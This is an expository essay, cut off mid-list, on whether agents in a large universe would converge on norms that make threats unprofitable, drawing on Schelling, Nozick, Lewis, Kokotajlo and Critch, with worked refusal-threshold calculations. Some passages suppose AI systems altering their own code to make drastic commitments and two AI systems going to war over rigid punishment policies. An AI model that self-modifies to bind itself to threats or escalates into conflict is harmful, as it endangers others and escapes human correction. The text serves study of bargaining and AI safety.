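# Shared norms among distant agents in a large universe as a check on threats

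## Threats and norms among agents who can never communicate

One branch of decision theory concerns agents so far apart that they can never exchange a signal. Some writers argue that such agents would still settle on common norms, including respecting one another's boundaries and refusing extortion, and that threats would therefore seldom benefit those who make them. The argument draws on the bargaining theory that economists developed during the Cold War, the philosophy of convention, and, most recently, writing, much of it on internet forums, about influence between agents who have no contact.

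### Influence without a signal

In this literature, a large universe is a universe or multiverse big enough to hold very many civilizations that can never reach one another. No signal travels faster than light, and in an expanding universe, regions far enough apart recede too quickly for light to travel between them. Cosmologists have not settled whether the real universe is large in this sense, but the argument assumes it is.

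The twin prisoner's dilemma is the usual challenge to the ordinary view that civilizations that can never communicate have no reason to consider each other. In this thought experiment, a deterministic computer program wants money only for itself, not for its copies. Someone copies it exactly, places the two copies too far apart to signal each other before choosing, and gives them identical inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand dollars for itself.

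Under causal decision theory, which many philosophers favour, an agent holds fixed everything that its act cannot cause and then chooses the act with the best consequences. If a copy starts out 99 per cent sure that its twin will take the thousand dollars, it calculates that sending the money is worth $10,000 to it on average, from the 1 per cent chance of receiving a million, and that taking the thousand is worth $11,000. Taking is worth $1,000 more whatever probability the copy starts with, so both copies take and each ends up with a thousand dollars.

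Yet the two copies run the same code on the same inputs, so they cannot choose differently. Either both send and each receives a million, or both take the thousand. No copy should therefore expect the $10,000 figure for sending. Evidential decision theory, the best-known rival to causal decision theory, counts an agent's own choice as evidence about the rest of the world and recommends sending the money. A causal decision theorist can still answer that the other copy's choice does not depend on one's own, so taking the thousand leaves one richer whatever the other copy does. Those who find this answer unconvincing speak of acausal influence, which is influence between agents who exchange no signals and rely only on reasoning about each other.

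The example of two exact copies is deliberately extreme. If one copy had a red hat and the other a blue one, or if the copying introduced small errors, their choices might still be strongly, though not perfectly, correlated. That correlation still seems worth taking into account, but the intuition that it matters weakens as the copies become less alike, and civilizations that evolved separately are not copies of each other. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether shared reasoning can correlate their choices as copying does here.

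Distant agents also need something to gain or lose from each other, which they have if they care about events in places they will never see. In his 2023 post "Acausal normalcy", the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one civilization that values animal welfare and another that values beautiful paperclips. Without any contact, the first could make some paperclips in its own region and the second could give some animals happy lives, each expecting the other to do its part. The same setup also allows a threat, in which the paperclip-lovers resolve to make animals suffer in their own region unless the other civilization produces paperclips.

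### What counts as a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined threats by the threatener's own preferences. A person who makes a threat says that he will harm someone unless they comply, although carrying out the harm would also leave him worse off and he would plainly prefer not to do it when the time came. This preference separates threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police has every reason to call them, so he is only giving true information about what he will do. If he says that he will shoot, Schelling counts it as a threat.

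Offers are harder to distinguish from threats, because both are conditional. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can both tell someone that she will die unless she pays. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" separates threats from offers by comparing each proposal to a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essay has influenced almost all later analytic work on coercion. Someone who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so a proposal to harm her for keeping it leaves her worse off than the baseline. A customer who declines to pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one, so a salesman who withholds it leaves her no worse off. By the same test, a civilization that merely declines to make paperclips threatens nobody, however much others want it to make them.

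Whether a proposal counts as a threat can depend on whether "normal" means what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick called it a threat because the slave himself would prefer the moral baseline. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also titled *Coercion*, went further and tied the baseline to what the recipient ought to have, which in many cases means her rights.

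Distance makes this ambiguity worse. Civilizations that have never dealt with each other have no record of what is usual between them. If the paperclip-lovers have always mistreated animals for their own reasons, a proposal to stop in return for paperclips could be either extortion or trade. An agent that intends to refuse every threat has to decide which it is, and it can hardly do that without some view of what each party is entitled to.

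Nozick's conditions for coercion also require that the threatener communicate a claim to the target and that the target find it credible. Schelling likewise wrote that a commitment must reach the threatened party to constrain anyone. Agents without contact cannot literally meet either requirement, so the target has to infer the threat instead of receiving it. The target concludes, from what it knows about possible minds, that some distant agent is disposed to do harm unless agents like the target comply. The distant agent has adopted that disposition because it foresees that targets will reach this conclusion. If the target never considers the matter, or cannot tell what the distant agent would do, the supposed threat does not influence it.

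Nozick counted only successful attempts as coercion, which suits an inquiry into whether someone acted freely. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes such accounts as "coercee-focused", since they explain coercion by how the recipient's situation changes. Whether threats are worth making depends on the threatener's situation, and failed threats matter most there, because a threatener that is refused and carries out the harm uses resources and gains nothing.

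### Why a costly threat needs commitment behind it

In an invented example, a target would lose 10 units by complying with a threat and 50 if the threat were carried out, while the threatener would lose 5 by carrying it out. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would gain the threatener nothing and lose it 5 units, because it can no longer prevent the refusal. A target that sees this will refuse. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion will not believe him unless the man has somehow left himself no choice.

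To commit is to deliberately give up some of one's later choices. A buyer might make a single final offer and arrange to suffer a severe penalty if he changes it, so that the seller must accept or lose the sale. The buyer has fixed what he will do, whereas someone making a threat fixes how they will respond to what the other does. In the numerical example, once the threatener has committed to inflicting the harm if the target refuses, the target loses 10 by complying and 50 by refusing, so a target that considers only those two losses complies.

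A threat can work even if the harm is not certain. The target has reason to comply if refusing would raise the chance of harm enough, and with these numbers an increase of more than 20 percentage points is enough, because a fifth of 50 is 10. So a threatener who is equally likely to do the harm either way gives the target no reason to comply, however terrible the harm.

The game theorists Luce and Raiffa had tied plausible threats to the thought "this will hurt you more than it hurts me". Schelling disagreed. If commitment makes a threat credible, a party that stands to lose more than its target can still threaten effectively, as long as it can bind itself to follow through. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that threats are also attractive because a successful threat, unlike a successful promise, never has to be carried out. As long as targets give in, the threatener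 in the example collects its gain without spending the 5 units.

Targets can also commit themselves. A refusal policy is a settled disposition not to give in to threats, even when giving in would do the target less harm once the threat is made. A would-be threatener that can foresee the policy has little reason to make the threat. But when both sides can bind themselves, each gains by doing so first, which leads to a contest known as a commitment race. Distant agents could not use contracts or wagers to commit themselves. Their commitments would have to be part of how they make decisions, and would work only on agents able to infer how they decide.

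### Norms, boundaries and imposed rules

A refusal policy protects the agent that holds it. In the argument about a large universe, refusal would also be a norm, meaning a standard of behaviour that agents follow partly because they expect others to follow it. The closest model is David Lewis's account of social convention in *Convention* (1969). According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account and the work that followed it are still arguably the received view in philosophy. In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do.

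No enforcer can travel between civilizations that are out of reach of one another, so any standard they share has to rest largely on what they expect of each other. Americans drive on the right, and the police punish drivers who do not, but Lewis thought the punishment made no important difference, because a driver who expected everyone else to keep left would keep left too. By contrast, people obey a rule imposed by one strong party because of the enforcer, and might well stop if the enforcer went away.

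People can form a convention without meeting to agree on it. David Hume's example was two men who row a boat in a common rhythm without having exchanged promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes W. V. Quine's challenge to accounts that rely on tacit agreement: "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" David Lewis replied with a theory that explains convention by mutual expectation, where others had used agreement.

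That reply helps agents who share a past more than agents who do not. Lewis's conventions typically persist through precedent. People have seen others conform and expect them to continue, so they conform too. Hume's rowers can at least feel each other's strokes. Civilizations that have never observed one another would need some other basis for coordination, perhaps a focal point, which is an option that stands out to anyone who must match another's choice without communicating.

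Because agents' interests conflict, a norm against extortion is also not a clear case of convention in Lewis's sense, even if everyone keeps it. Lewis imagined people who want to dress like the majority but would also like a few others to dress differently, so that they have someone to sneer at. Even if they all dressed alike, he denied that this would be a genuine convention, because they do not all want everyone to conform. Similarly, an agent well placed to extort others would rather its targets gave in, whatever it thinks of refusal elsewhere.

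In another of Lewis's examples, which is closer to the subject, each person wants exclusive use of some land and nobody thinks it worth the trouble to take over anyone else's. Any existing division of the land is then a convention, and each person keeps to one portion and stays off the rest. The lines between portions are boundaries. In general, a boundary separates what one agent controls from what others control, and respecting it means crossing only with consent. Lewis assumed that nobody would find seizure worthwhile, but anyone arguing that threats are rarely worthwhile has to establish something very close to that.

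### The argument and its premises

Critch's post is the best-known statement of the idea that distant agents would converge on norms. Critch mainly argues that a civilization does better to ask what standards reasoning beings everywhere would find broadly agreeable than to seek bargains with one remote partner at a time. Simulating a partner in detail takes a lot of computation, he argues, while reasoning about what others would endorse takes comparatively little. He thinks humans have long done something like this under the name of moral philosophy.

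Critch's leading candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, which in his examples range from cell membranes and skin to fences, computer firewalls and national borders. On the cosmic scale, he thinks a civilization should obtain consent before filling another's surroundings with copies of itself or its artefacts. He postpones the full case for singling out boundaries, and he does not argue in the post that agents would converge on refusing extortion. Such a refusal does not automatically follow from respect for boundaries. A civilization that mistreats animals in its own region to influence someone far away has crossed the animals' boundaries, but not any boundary around its target's territory.

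Critch does not claim much practical force for these norms. He writes that they are not laws of physics and that humans plainly do not all follow them already. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically, and he says the norms neither solve the problem of keeping humanity safe from AI nor make it less important. He agreed with a reader who objected that such norms were unlikely to matter for how humanity fares in its present dealings with AI. He also expects civilizations to disagree internally about what the norms are, and he advises readers to take time to decide whether they want to be influenced by them at all.

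Put in steps, the argument that these norms would make threats rare is as follows. Each step leaves something to establish.

1. A large universe contains very many agents who can reason about agents elsewhere. It may also contain many who cannot, or who have nothing to offer those who can, and the norm might fail to restrain or protect them.
2. The capable agents do reason about one another. For this to support a norm, each must be able to rely on the others' compliance without any contact that would confirm it.
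3. Their reasoning brings them to the same norms. That calls for some route by which separated reasoners could arrive at one standard, and for grounds to think that rival standards would not serve equally well.
4. The norms include respecting boundaries and refusing extortion. Even if agents did converge on refusal, it would have to survive the presence of some who give in and some who threaten regardless.
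5. Threats therefore seldom pay. This conclusion depends on how far refusal really removes the profit from a threat, and on whether anything could punish a violator from afar if refusal alone were not enough.

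## Why a policy of refusing threats can make them unprofitable

An agent that refuses a threat suffers a large loss whenever the threatener carries it out, so a policy of refusing benefits the agent only by making threats less frequent. How much less frequent they must become depends on what each side could lose, and is easy to calculate in a small game with invented numbers. A target holds 10 units, and a threatener demands 4 of them. If the target refuses, the threatener can destroy 6 of the target's units by giving up 1 of its own.

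| What happens | Target ends with | Threatener gains |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener makes no threat | 10 | 0 |
| The target pays | 6 | 4 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does the harm | 4 | −1 |

### Refusing once and refusing as a policy

Once the threatener has committed to carrying out its threat, the target can pay and keep 6 or refuse and end up with 4. A target that compares only these two outcomes will always pay.

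The comparison changes if threateners can foresee what a target would do. Some will threaten only targets that would pay, while others will ignore the target's policy and threaten anyway. If threateners never pass over a payer, a target that always pays ends with 6. A target that always refuses keeps all 10 when it meets a threatener who considers its policy, and ends with 4 when it meets one who ignores it. If half of all threateners ignore the policy, the refuser averages 7. If two thirds ignore it, the refuser averages 6, the same as the payer, so refusing is the better policy as long as the share is below two thirds.

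That two thirds is the demand divided by the harm, 4 over 6, and the threatener chooses both. Suppose the target valued avoiding the harm at 60 instead of 6, perhaps because the threatener would torment beings the target cares about. Refusing would then be the better policy only if fewer than one in fifteen threateners ignored it. A threat is therefore much harder to refuse when the harm is extreme and the demand is small.

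The calculation also depends on how often payers face threats. If a payer faced one only 30 per cent of the time, it would lose 1.2 units on average, and a refuser would do better only if it faced threats less than 20 per cent of the time. With the original numbers, refusal has to prevent more than a third of the threats the target would otherwise face. If nobody can foresee that a target will refuse, its refusal prevents no threats, and it loses 6 units instead of 4.

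Refusing a threat reliably keeps the threatener from profiting, but a target that refuses can still suffer a great deal if the threatener carries out the threat anyway.

### How many refusers it takes

Some threateners may threaten everyone because they can't tell who would refuse and who would comply. Among distant agents, this would mean being disposed to harm anyone in some very broad class who doesn't comply. Making threats at random loses the threatener more than it gains if the share of refusers in the population is above a certain level, called the refusal threshold.

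Let G be what the threatener gains when a target pays, C what it costs the threatener to carry out a threat, and r the share of refusers. A threat made at random brings in G with probability 1 − r and costs C with probability r, so its average value is

(1 − r)G − rC

If a threatener gains G when the target gives in and loses C when the target refuses, threatening a randomly chosen target loses on average when the share of refusers, r, is greater than G/(G + C). In the game, G is 4 and C is 1, so the threshold is 80 per cent. The threatener gains half a unit per threat on average if 70 per cent of targets are refusers, and loses half a unit if 90 per cent are.

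The threshold rises as the threatener loses less by carrying out a threat, because each target that gives in then makes up for more refusals. If the threatener lost 0.1 instead of 1 by doing the harm, threats would remain profitable until almost 98 per cent of targets refused. With a loss of 0.01, the figure is 99.75 per cent. The loss might well be this small for distant threats, since a civilization with the resources of many star systems would need only a tiny fraction of them to mistreat some animals in its own region.

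Making a threat can also take effort, whether or not the target gives in. A distant threatener would have to work out what sorts of agents exist elsewhere and what would influence them. If that effort reduced its payoff by half a unit per threat, the threshold in the original game would fall from 80 to 70 per cent. The effect is larger when the harm is easier to carry out. If doing the harm reduced the threatener's payoff by only 0.01, the same effort would lower the refusal rate at which threats stop being profitable from 99.75 to about 87 per cent. The argument that threats would be rare is therefore considerably stronger if reasoning about distant minds is laborious, provided that it isn't so laborious that nobody can foresee a refusal.

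Below the threshold, refusals leave targets worse off as a group, so a norm of refusal that many agents follow, but not quite enough, could do more harm than no norm at all. If every target gives in, each loses 4. If 79 per cent refuse, random threats still bring in a small profit, so threateners keep making them, and the average target loses about 5.6. Once more than 80 per cent refuse, threats become unprofitable, and a threatener that cares about its own gains stops making them.

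A refuser facing random threats loses 2 units more than a payer, although everyone benefits if the threshold is reached. Each target therefore has a reason to let others do the refusing, which could affect whether the norm lasts.

### Threats aimed at likely payers

A threatener that can predict how targets will respond can choose which ones to threaten. Suppose 90 of 100 targets refuse threats and 10 give in, and the threatener's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time for both groups. It correctly predicts that 9 of the 10 will give in and wrongly predicts the same of 9 of the 90 refusers, so half of the 18 targets it expects to give in will refuse. Threatening one of these 18 still gains 1.5 units on average, whereas threatening a random target would lose half a unit. Prediction can therefore make threats profitable even when the share of refusers is well above the 80 per cent threshold.

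The general condition is easiest to state as a ratio. If the threatener's predictions are right with probability a, threats against flagged targets lose money only when the number of refusers for every payer is greater than

(G/C) × a/(1 − a)

If predictions are no better than a coin toss, the required ratio is 4 refusers to 1 payer, which is the same 80 per cent threshold as before. At 90 per cent accuracy the ratio rises to 36 to 1, or just over 97 per cent refusers, and at 99 per cent accuracy it rises to 396 to 1. When the threatener can predict well, a population is therefore safe from selective threats only if almost everyone in it refuses.

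Prediction also makes refusal more rewarding for the individual. In the population of 100, the threatener flags a payer 90 per cent of the time, so payers lose 3.6 units on average, while refusers lose only 0.6. With these payoffs, refusers do better than payers whenever the threatener's accuracy is above 60 per cent. Payers who see this and can change their policy have good reason to become refusers, and if enough of them do, selective threats become unprofitable too. If payers can't change their policy, the threats continue and fall mostly on them.

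Distance also gives the threatener more to predict. A robber can see whether the victim has handed over the wallet, but a distant threatener never finds out whether its target has complied, and must predict that too. Suppose it does the harm whenever it predicts refusal. A wrong prediction may then lead it to harm a target that complies or spare one that refuses. With the original numbers, complying is worthwhile only if the threatener predicts correctly more than five times in six. If the harm is 60 instead of 6, however, an accuracy of a little over 53 per cent is enough, so distance gives good protection only against moderate threats.

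### The race to commit first

The calculations so far treat the share of threateners who ignore a target's policy as given. But a threatener might decide to ignore the policy, hoping that targets who foresee this will stop refusing threats. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, examines what happens when both sides reason this way.

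Kokotajlo argues that consequentialists are both bullies and cowards. He uses the word narrowly, for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and therefore don't care how their options came about, for example through somebody's earlier malice. On his account, they are bullies because they threaten anyone they think might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up for them. In the game above, a consequentialist threatener makes the threat because it expects 4 instead of 0, and a consequentialist target pays because it expects 6 instead of 4.

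Each side can exploit the other's willingness to back down by committing first, the threatener to its threat or the target to refusal. Kokotajlo compares this to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver notices in time to swerve.

In everyday life, reputation limits this kind of bullying. Even a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over their lunch money if they expect that giving in once would invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint can fail when the stakes are high or reputation matters little, and that even repeated dealings can support very lopsided outcomes. His worry applies to agents who never meet, because they cannot build a reputation with each other by the usual means.

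In Kokotajlo's account, an agent commits first if it settles its own policy before working out the other agent's, and the other works out that policy before settling its own. This order depends on what each agent learns as it reasons rather than on clock time, so civilizations that share no clock can still race to commit. Committing first matters because a consequentialist gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining worsens the pressure, because others are inferring how an agent thinks. The agent therefore cannot bluff and has a constant incentive to commit before thinking any longer.

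Early commitments are often bad ones. As a group, the agents would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before binding themselves, but each gains by binding itself sooner. If both commit without knowing of the other's commitment, the target refuses and the threatener does the harm, leaving the threatener with −1 and the target with 4. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying and later go to war because they drew the line between bullying and a reasonable request in slightly different places.

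Kokotajlo gives two replies to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. One is that an AI system could make drastic commitments much more easily than a human can, by altering its own code. The other is that people do fight and extort each other, especially in conditions of anarchy. The second reply seems more relevant to distant civilizations, because there are no police between them. Most families would probably pay a ransom, and where kidnapping is nonetheless rare, effective police deserve much of the credit.

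Kokotajlo describes his claims as weakly held and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The refusal threshold suggests one limit to it. A bully gains by committing early only if its targets are likely to give in. If it expects more than 80 per cent of them to refuse regardless, and can't identify the rest, it loses money by committing early, just as it would by committing late. But the same reasoning encourages threats if threateners expect most targets to pay. Either expectation can prove correct, depending on whether the population refuses or pays, and the game itself doesn't determine which kind of population distant agents would be in.

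### Refusing whoever committed first

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when later information makes another act look better. In the standard example, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying only loses $100, and most decision theories recommend keeping the money unless the agent committed to paying beforehand. An updateless agent pays even without such a commitment, because paying was part of the best policy.

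By the same reasoning, an updateless target should refuse even a threatener that has already bound itself, if the target's initial beliefs implied that fewer than two thirds of threateners would ignore its policy. Refusing was the better policy given those beliefs, so the target refuses now even though this threatener ignored the policy, no matter how early the threatener committed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have therefore argued that races to commit first are a problem only for agents who reward whoever commits first, and that properly rational agents would not reward them.

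Blanket refusal can be wasteful, though, when two agents honestly differ about what is fair. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If responders rejected every offer they thought unfair, two agents who put the fair share at $5 and $4.99 could end up with nothing. Yudkowsky's informal proposal is meant to avoid this. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls the general rule the Fair Policy, under which an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are.

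A responder who thinks $5 is fair could accept a proposer's demand for $6 with a probability of slightly less than five sixths. The proposer can then expect slightly less than the $5 it would have received by making a fair offer. If the proposer demands $5.01, the responder can accept more than 99 times in 100, so small disagreements cost very little.

A similar rule would let the target in the threat game give in occasionally. If it gives in just under 20 per cent of the time, the threatener gains 4 in those cases and loses 1 in the others, so on average it ends up slightly worse off than if it had made no threat. The refusal threshold is the same as before, because a single target that refuses four times in five is as unrewarding as a population in which four in five always refuse. The target ends with almost 4.4 units on average instead of 4. This benefit nearly vanishes when the threatener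 loses little by carrying out the threat. If it lost only 0.01, the target could give in no more than about once in 400 threats without rewarding them. The target also has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If it has no idea, it can be sure of not rewarding the threat only by always refusing.

According to *ultimatum game*, nobody has derived a formal solution to this bargaining problem from first principles. The proposal describes how a sensible agent might behave in particular games and shows that an agent can refuse without retaliating endlessly. It does not establish that every capable agent would behave this way.

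### When neither side will respond to the other

DiGiovanni, who researches bargaining between AI systems, argues that the Fair Policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to the agent's. He sees no good reason to be confident that either condition holds. An agent with the Fair Policy does not adjust its demand to others' demands, because adjusting would leave it open to exploitation. The other side might avoid adjusting for the same reason, and demand more because it expects many agents to comply with a demand that cannot change.

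Part of Yudkowsky's case, as DiGiovanni reads it, is an analogy with the prisoner's dilemma. Ideally rational agents who understood each other ought to escape mutual defection, so one might expect them to escape bargaining conflicts too. DiGiovanni replies that the two problems differ. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma can agree to aim for mutual cooperation, and each can promise to cooperate if the other does. In bargaining, the players want different outcomes, and such promises do not settle which outcome they should aim for. The threat game is clearly a bargaining problem, because the target wants there to be no threat, the threatener wants its 4 units, and no outcome improves on both.

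Updatelessness doesn't remove the difficulty, because a threatener can be updateless too. DiGiovanni points out that if neither side lets its choice depend on what it learns of the other's, they are back to playing Chicken simultaneously, and the more each initially expected the other to back down, the more reason it has to be aggressive. In the threat game, suppose an updateless threatener initially believed that 70 per cent of targets refuse. Committing to threats was then worth half a unit on average, so it commits. Suppose also that an updateless target initially believed that only 20 per cent of threateners ignore a target's policy. Refusing was then worth 8.8 units on average and paying was worth 6, so it refuses. When these two agents meet, the threatener does the harm, although each followed the policy that looked best given its initial beliefs and both may have been right about the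 averages.

This seems to be a decisive objection to the claim that updatelessness by itself would end commitment races. An updateless target refuses to reward an early commitment, but that protects it only from threateners whose choices depend on whether targets would reward one. The reply to Kokotajlo therefore works if threateners consider the possibility of refusal and take it seriously before they commit, but not if they have committed to ignoring it.

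It is also unclear how many agents would be updateless. DiGiovanni thinks that acting on all of one's information works well in the great majority of situations, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit just when a threat makes giving in look attractive. Others might not believe that it would. He also doesn't think competition clearly favours updateless agents. An agent benefits from a disposition only if others know about it and change their behaviour in response, and distant threateners can learn of a refusal policy only by inference.

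An agent does not have to be updateless to refuse threats. A causal decision theorist who expects threats can bind itself in advance to refuse them, provided that its commitment will influence those who might threaten it. DiGiovanni also expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, but he thinks some writers are too confident that this must happen.

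It is also hard to decide how much an agent should let what it learns influence its actions. A driver in Chicken who waits to see what the other does, and swerves only if necessary, will never crash, but anyone who foresees this can safely drive straight at him. If he ignores the other driver, nobody can exploit him in this way, but he may crash. Thinking hard about what the other driver is likely to do can make him exploitable too, because it can produce the same knowledge as watching. Agents who reason about each other from afar therefore face this problem as much as drivers on the same road.

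An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Defenders of updatelessness conclude that the agent need not remain ignorant, since no knowledge can harm it. But the earlier self had to use the beliefs it had at the time to decide which facts its later choices should depend on. Those beliefs may have been poor, particularly about minds far more complicated than any it had considered. Agents who started from different beliefs may well decide differently, and then their policies can clash even if each is consistent.

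Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. More capable agents tend to solve problems that defeat less capable ones, as long as the problem stays the same. As a Go program improves, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, since smarter agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to exploit others who are just as smart. The argument that threats will be rare depends on coordination improving faster than exploitation, and whether it does is an open question.

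### Agents that turn themselves into rocks

A more optimistic view is that commitment races are a technical problem that very capable agents could solve, mainly because distant agents are not short of time. An agent that wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment can think about its own policy for as long as it needs, and only then model the other in detail.

This seems right about careful simulation but less convincing about reasoning in general. An agent can presumably choose not to run a detailed model of a distant threatener. It is harder to think carefully about which policy to adopt without forming any idea of what threateners are like, and a sufficiently accurate idea may give a threatener all the influence it needs. Also, two agents who deliberate separately may still choose incompatible policies, even with plenty of time.

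Graded penalties could limit the damage when two agents' policies turn out to be slightly incompatible. Suppose two agents start with half a pie each, and each has resolved to seek 51 per cent. Each has also resolved to destroy whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each round of penalties triggers another, but the rounds get smaller, and both agents end up with 47 per cent. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie rather than all of it. The method suits bargains in which both sides have some claim to a share. It helps less against a plain threat, where the threatener has created nothing to divide and the target thinks the threatener is entitled to nothing.

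The harder cases involve agents that don't respond to anything. In discussions of commitment races, a "rock" is an agent so simple and rigid that it makes its demand whatever anyone else does. Refusing a rock cannot change its behaviour, so a target that looks only at consequences will give in. An intelligent agent could then apparently profit by turning itself into a rock.

One answer is that any rock with real power was made by a more intelligent agent, or is what such an agent turned itself into, and that agent considered how others would respond. A target that refuses the rock is following a policy that makes creating rocks unprofitable, even though it isn't trying to influence the rock itself. Another answer is that an agent turning itself into a rock cannot count on being noticed in time, because its targets may have settled their own policies before considering it. It would then have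 to choose a demand that other inflexible agents could accept.

Some rocks may have become rocks without considering whether targets would pay them. A target that pays these rocks and refuses all others rewards agents for committing before they have thought about how others will respond, which is the behaviour that makes a race dangerous. Targets still have a reason to make this exception, because refusing such rocks deters nobody and paying one saves the target 2 units in the threat game.

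Schemers would also have a reason to pose as innocent rocks. If 20 per cent of the agents a target meets are innocent rocks, the target loses 1.2 units on average by refusing them and 0.8 by giving in, provided there are no impostors. Once impostors bring the total to 30 per cent, the target loses 1.2 by giving in as well, and with any more impostors it would have done better to refuse every rock. A target that expects many impostors will become suspicious of rocks in general, so the disguise stops working when many agents use it.

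This is a good argument against paying rocks, but it assumes that the number of rocks depends on how targets treat them. Refusal can discourage the schemers who create rocks, because they can reason about targets. It can't discourage an agent that never reasons about targets, unless the agent's simple reasoning is similar enough to the target's that their choices are correlated anyway. Such agents belong among the threateners who ignore a target's policy. If they make up only a small share of threateners, refusing every threatener remains the better policy in the game, though the target still loses 6 units in each encounter with one of these agents.

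## How separated reasoners could arrive at the same norm

The threat game doesn't settle whether distant agents would mostly refuse threats or mostly give in, and agents who have never observed one another have no precedents to follow. They might still arrive at the same standard through a focal point, as people can when they try to meet without agreeing on a place. Critch makes a similar argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), an essay about the moral verdicts that very different civilizations would give if they were all trying to give the same one.

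### Meeting in Paris

Critch starts with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris the next day, during daylight, but haven't set a place or an exact time. In one version, one of them has lost her phone and computer, so she doesn't know whether her friend has sent directions or whether he realizes that she can't receive them. In another, the phone network and the internet are down across the city. Both people know this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, which game theorists call common knowledge.

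Critch expects most people to pick the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but to feel much more confident in the second, because there each person knows that the other is also looking for the most guessable answer. Even a slight lead in popularity over other places becomes a large one if both people can see it and each expects the other to see it, because both then have a good reason to go to the tower.

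In a third version, ten randomly chosen strangers join and everyone tries to go where the largest group will be. Critch thinks this makes the tower a safer choice, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the tower over a single rival. A majority will then choose the tower about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11, and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

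He calls the other reason the Schelling participation effect. Walking across Paris takes time, so people who doubt that the meeting will happen may stay where they are. In a larger group, each person is more confident about the most popular answer and so more willing to walk. Knowing this about the others makes each person more confident still, so more of them walk. The process starts only if people are confident enough to begin with, for example because one landmark clearly stands out.

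Larger numbers reduce the effect of chance, but they don't show what the population is like. A visitor who is only 60 per cent sure that most people favour the tower doesn't become surer just because more strangers join. It helps him if the strangers have the same information as he does and know that they do, since they will then probably make the same guess.

A Parisian who read the essay thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, from which France measures its road distances. In New York, locals might choose the information booth at Grand Central, while tourists choose the Empire State Building. Critch agrees that the focal answer depends on the population. The more varied the population, the more its members must rely on what all of them know. Civilizations with no common history share no landmarks, so they would have to rely on whatever follows from being a civilization at all.

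### From a meeting place to a moral verdict

To apply the idea to morality, Critch turns any multiple-choice question into a coordination game. For a question Q and a population P, S(P,Q) is the question of which answer to Q would be the most common in P if the members answered separately, with little or no communication, and had common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. Someone asked "Is Asia big?" may wonder what the comparison is, but if she has to match the answers of many other people, she will confidently answer yes.

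The definition is circular, because the most common answer is whichever one people expect to be most common. If everyone expected "no", "no" would be correct. The question Q matters only because people think about it while choosing, and something about it has to make one answer stand out. Critch calls this starting point the base case.

The cosmic version of the question, C(Q), is S(G,Q), where G is a population broad enough to include every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. Critch treats the members of G as real, though nobody knows who they all are. Their common knowledge and shared aim are hypothetical. C(Q) is therefore about what real beings would answer in a hypothetical situation, and it can have a correct answer even if none of them has ever considered it.

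The possible answers to moral questions are "good" and "bad", which Critch uses in a deliberately weak sense. Calling lying bad means only that lying counts against a plan, other things being equal. He assumes little more about the words than that calling a behaviour good tends to encourage it and calling it bad tends to discourage it. This weak sense makes agreement easier to reach but limits its effect, because an agent may accept that a threat counts against a plan and still make the threat if it expects to gain enough.

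If even 50.1 per cent of G would say "good", then "good" is the cosmic answer, so almost every question of this kind has an answer, though it can be difficult to find. Critch imagines a practice that 10 per cent of G calls good and 20 per cent calls bad, both for simple reasons, while the other 70 per cent calls it good for a reason that is very hard to understand. Humans who know only the simple reasons might wrongly guess "bad".

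### Why "stealing is bad" stands out

Critch looks for base cases in what helps civilizations survive. He calls a norm scale-invariantly adaptive if it benefits the survival, growth or reproduction of civilizations at larger and larger scales of organization, from people within a group, to groups within a civilization, to civilizations that deal with one another. Because such a norm supports larger populations, he expects more of G to live under it than under its opposite.

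His main example is stealing, which he defines as crossing the resource boundaries of an agent, or of part of a larger system, that is capable of mutual coordination. The crossing must be without permission and must predictably upset expectations about who controls what. He excludes predation and parasitism where they are stable and expected. His argument has five steps.

1. The case for "stealing is bad" is easy to make. Anything that has plans and resources needs some of them to stay in place in order to function. This is as true of a cell, whose chemical pathways must not interfere with each other too much, as it is of a civilization.
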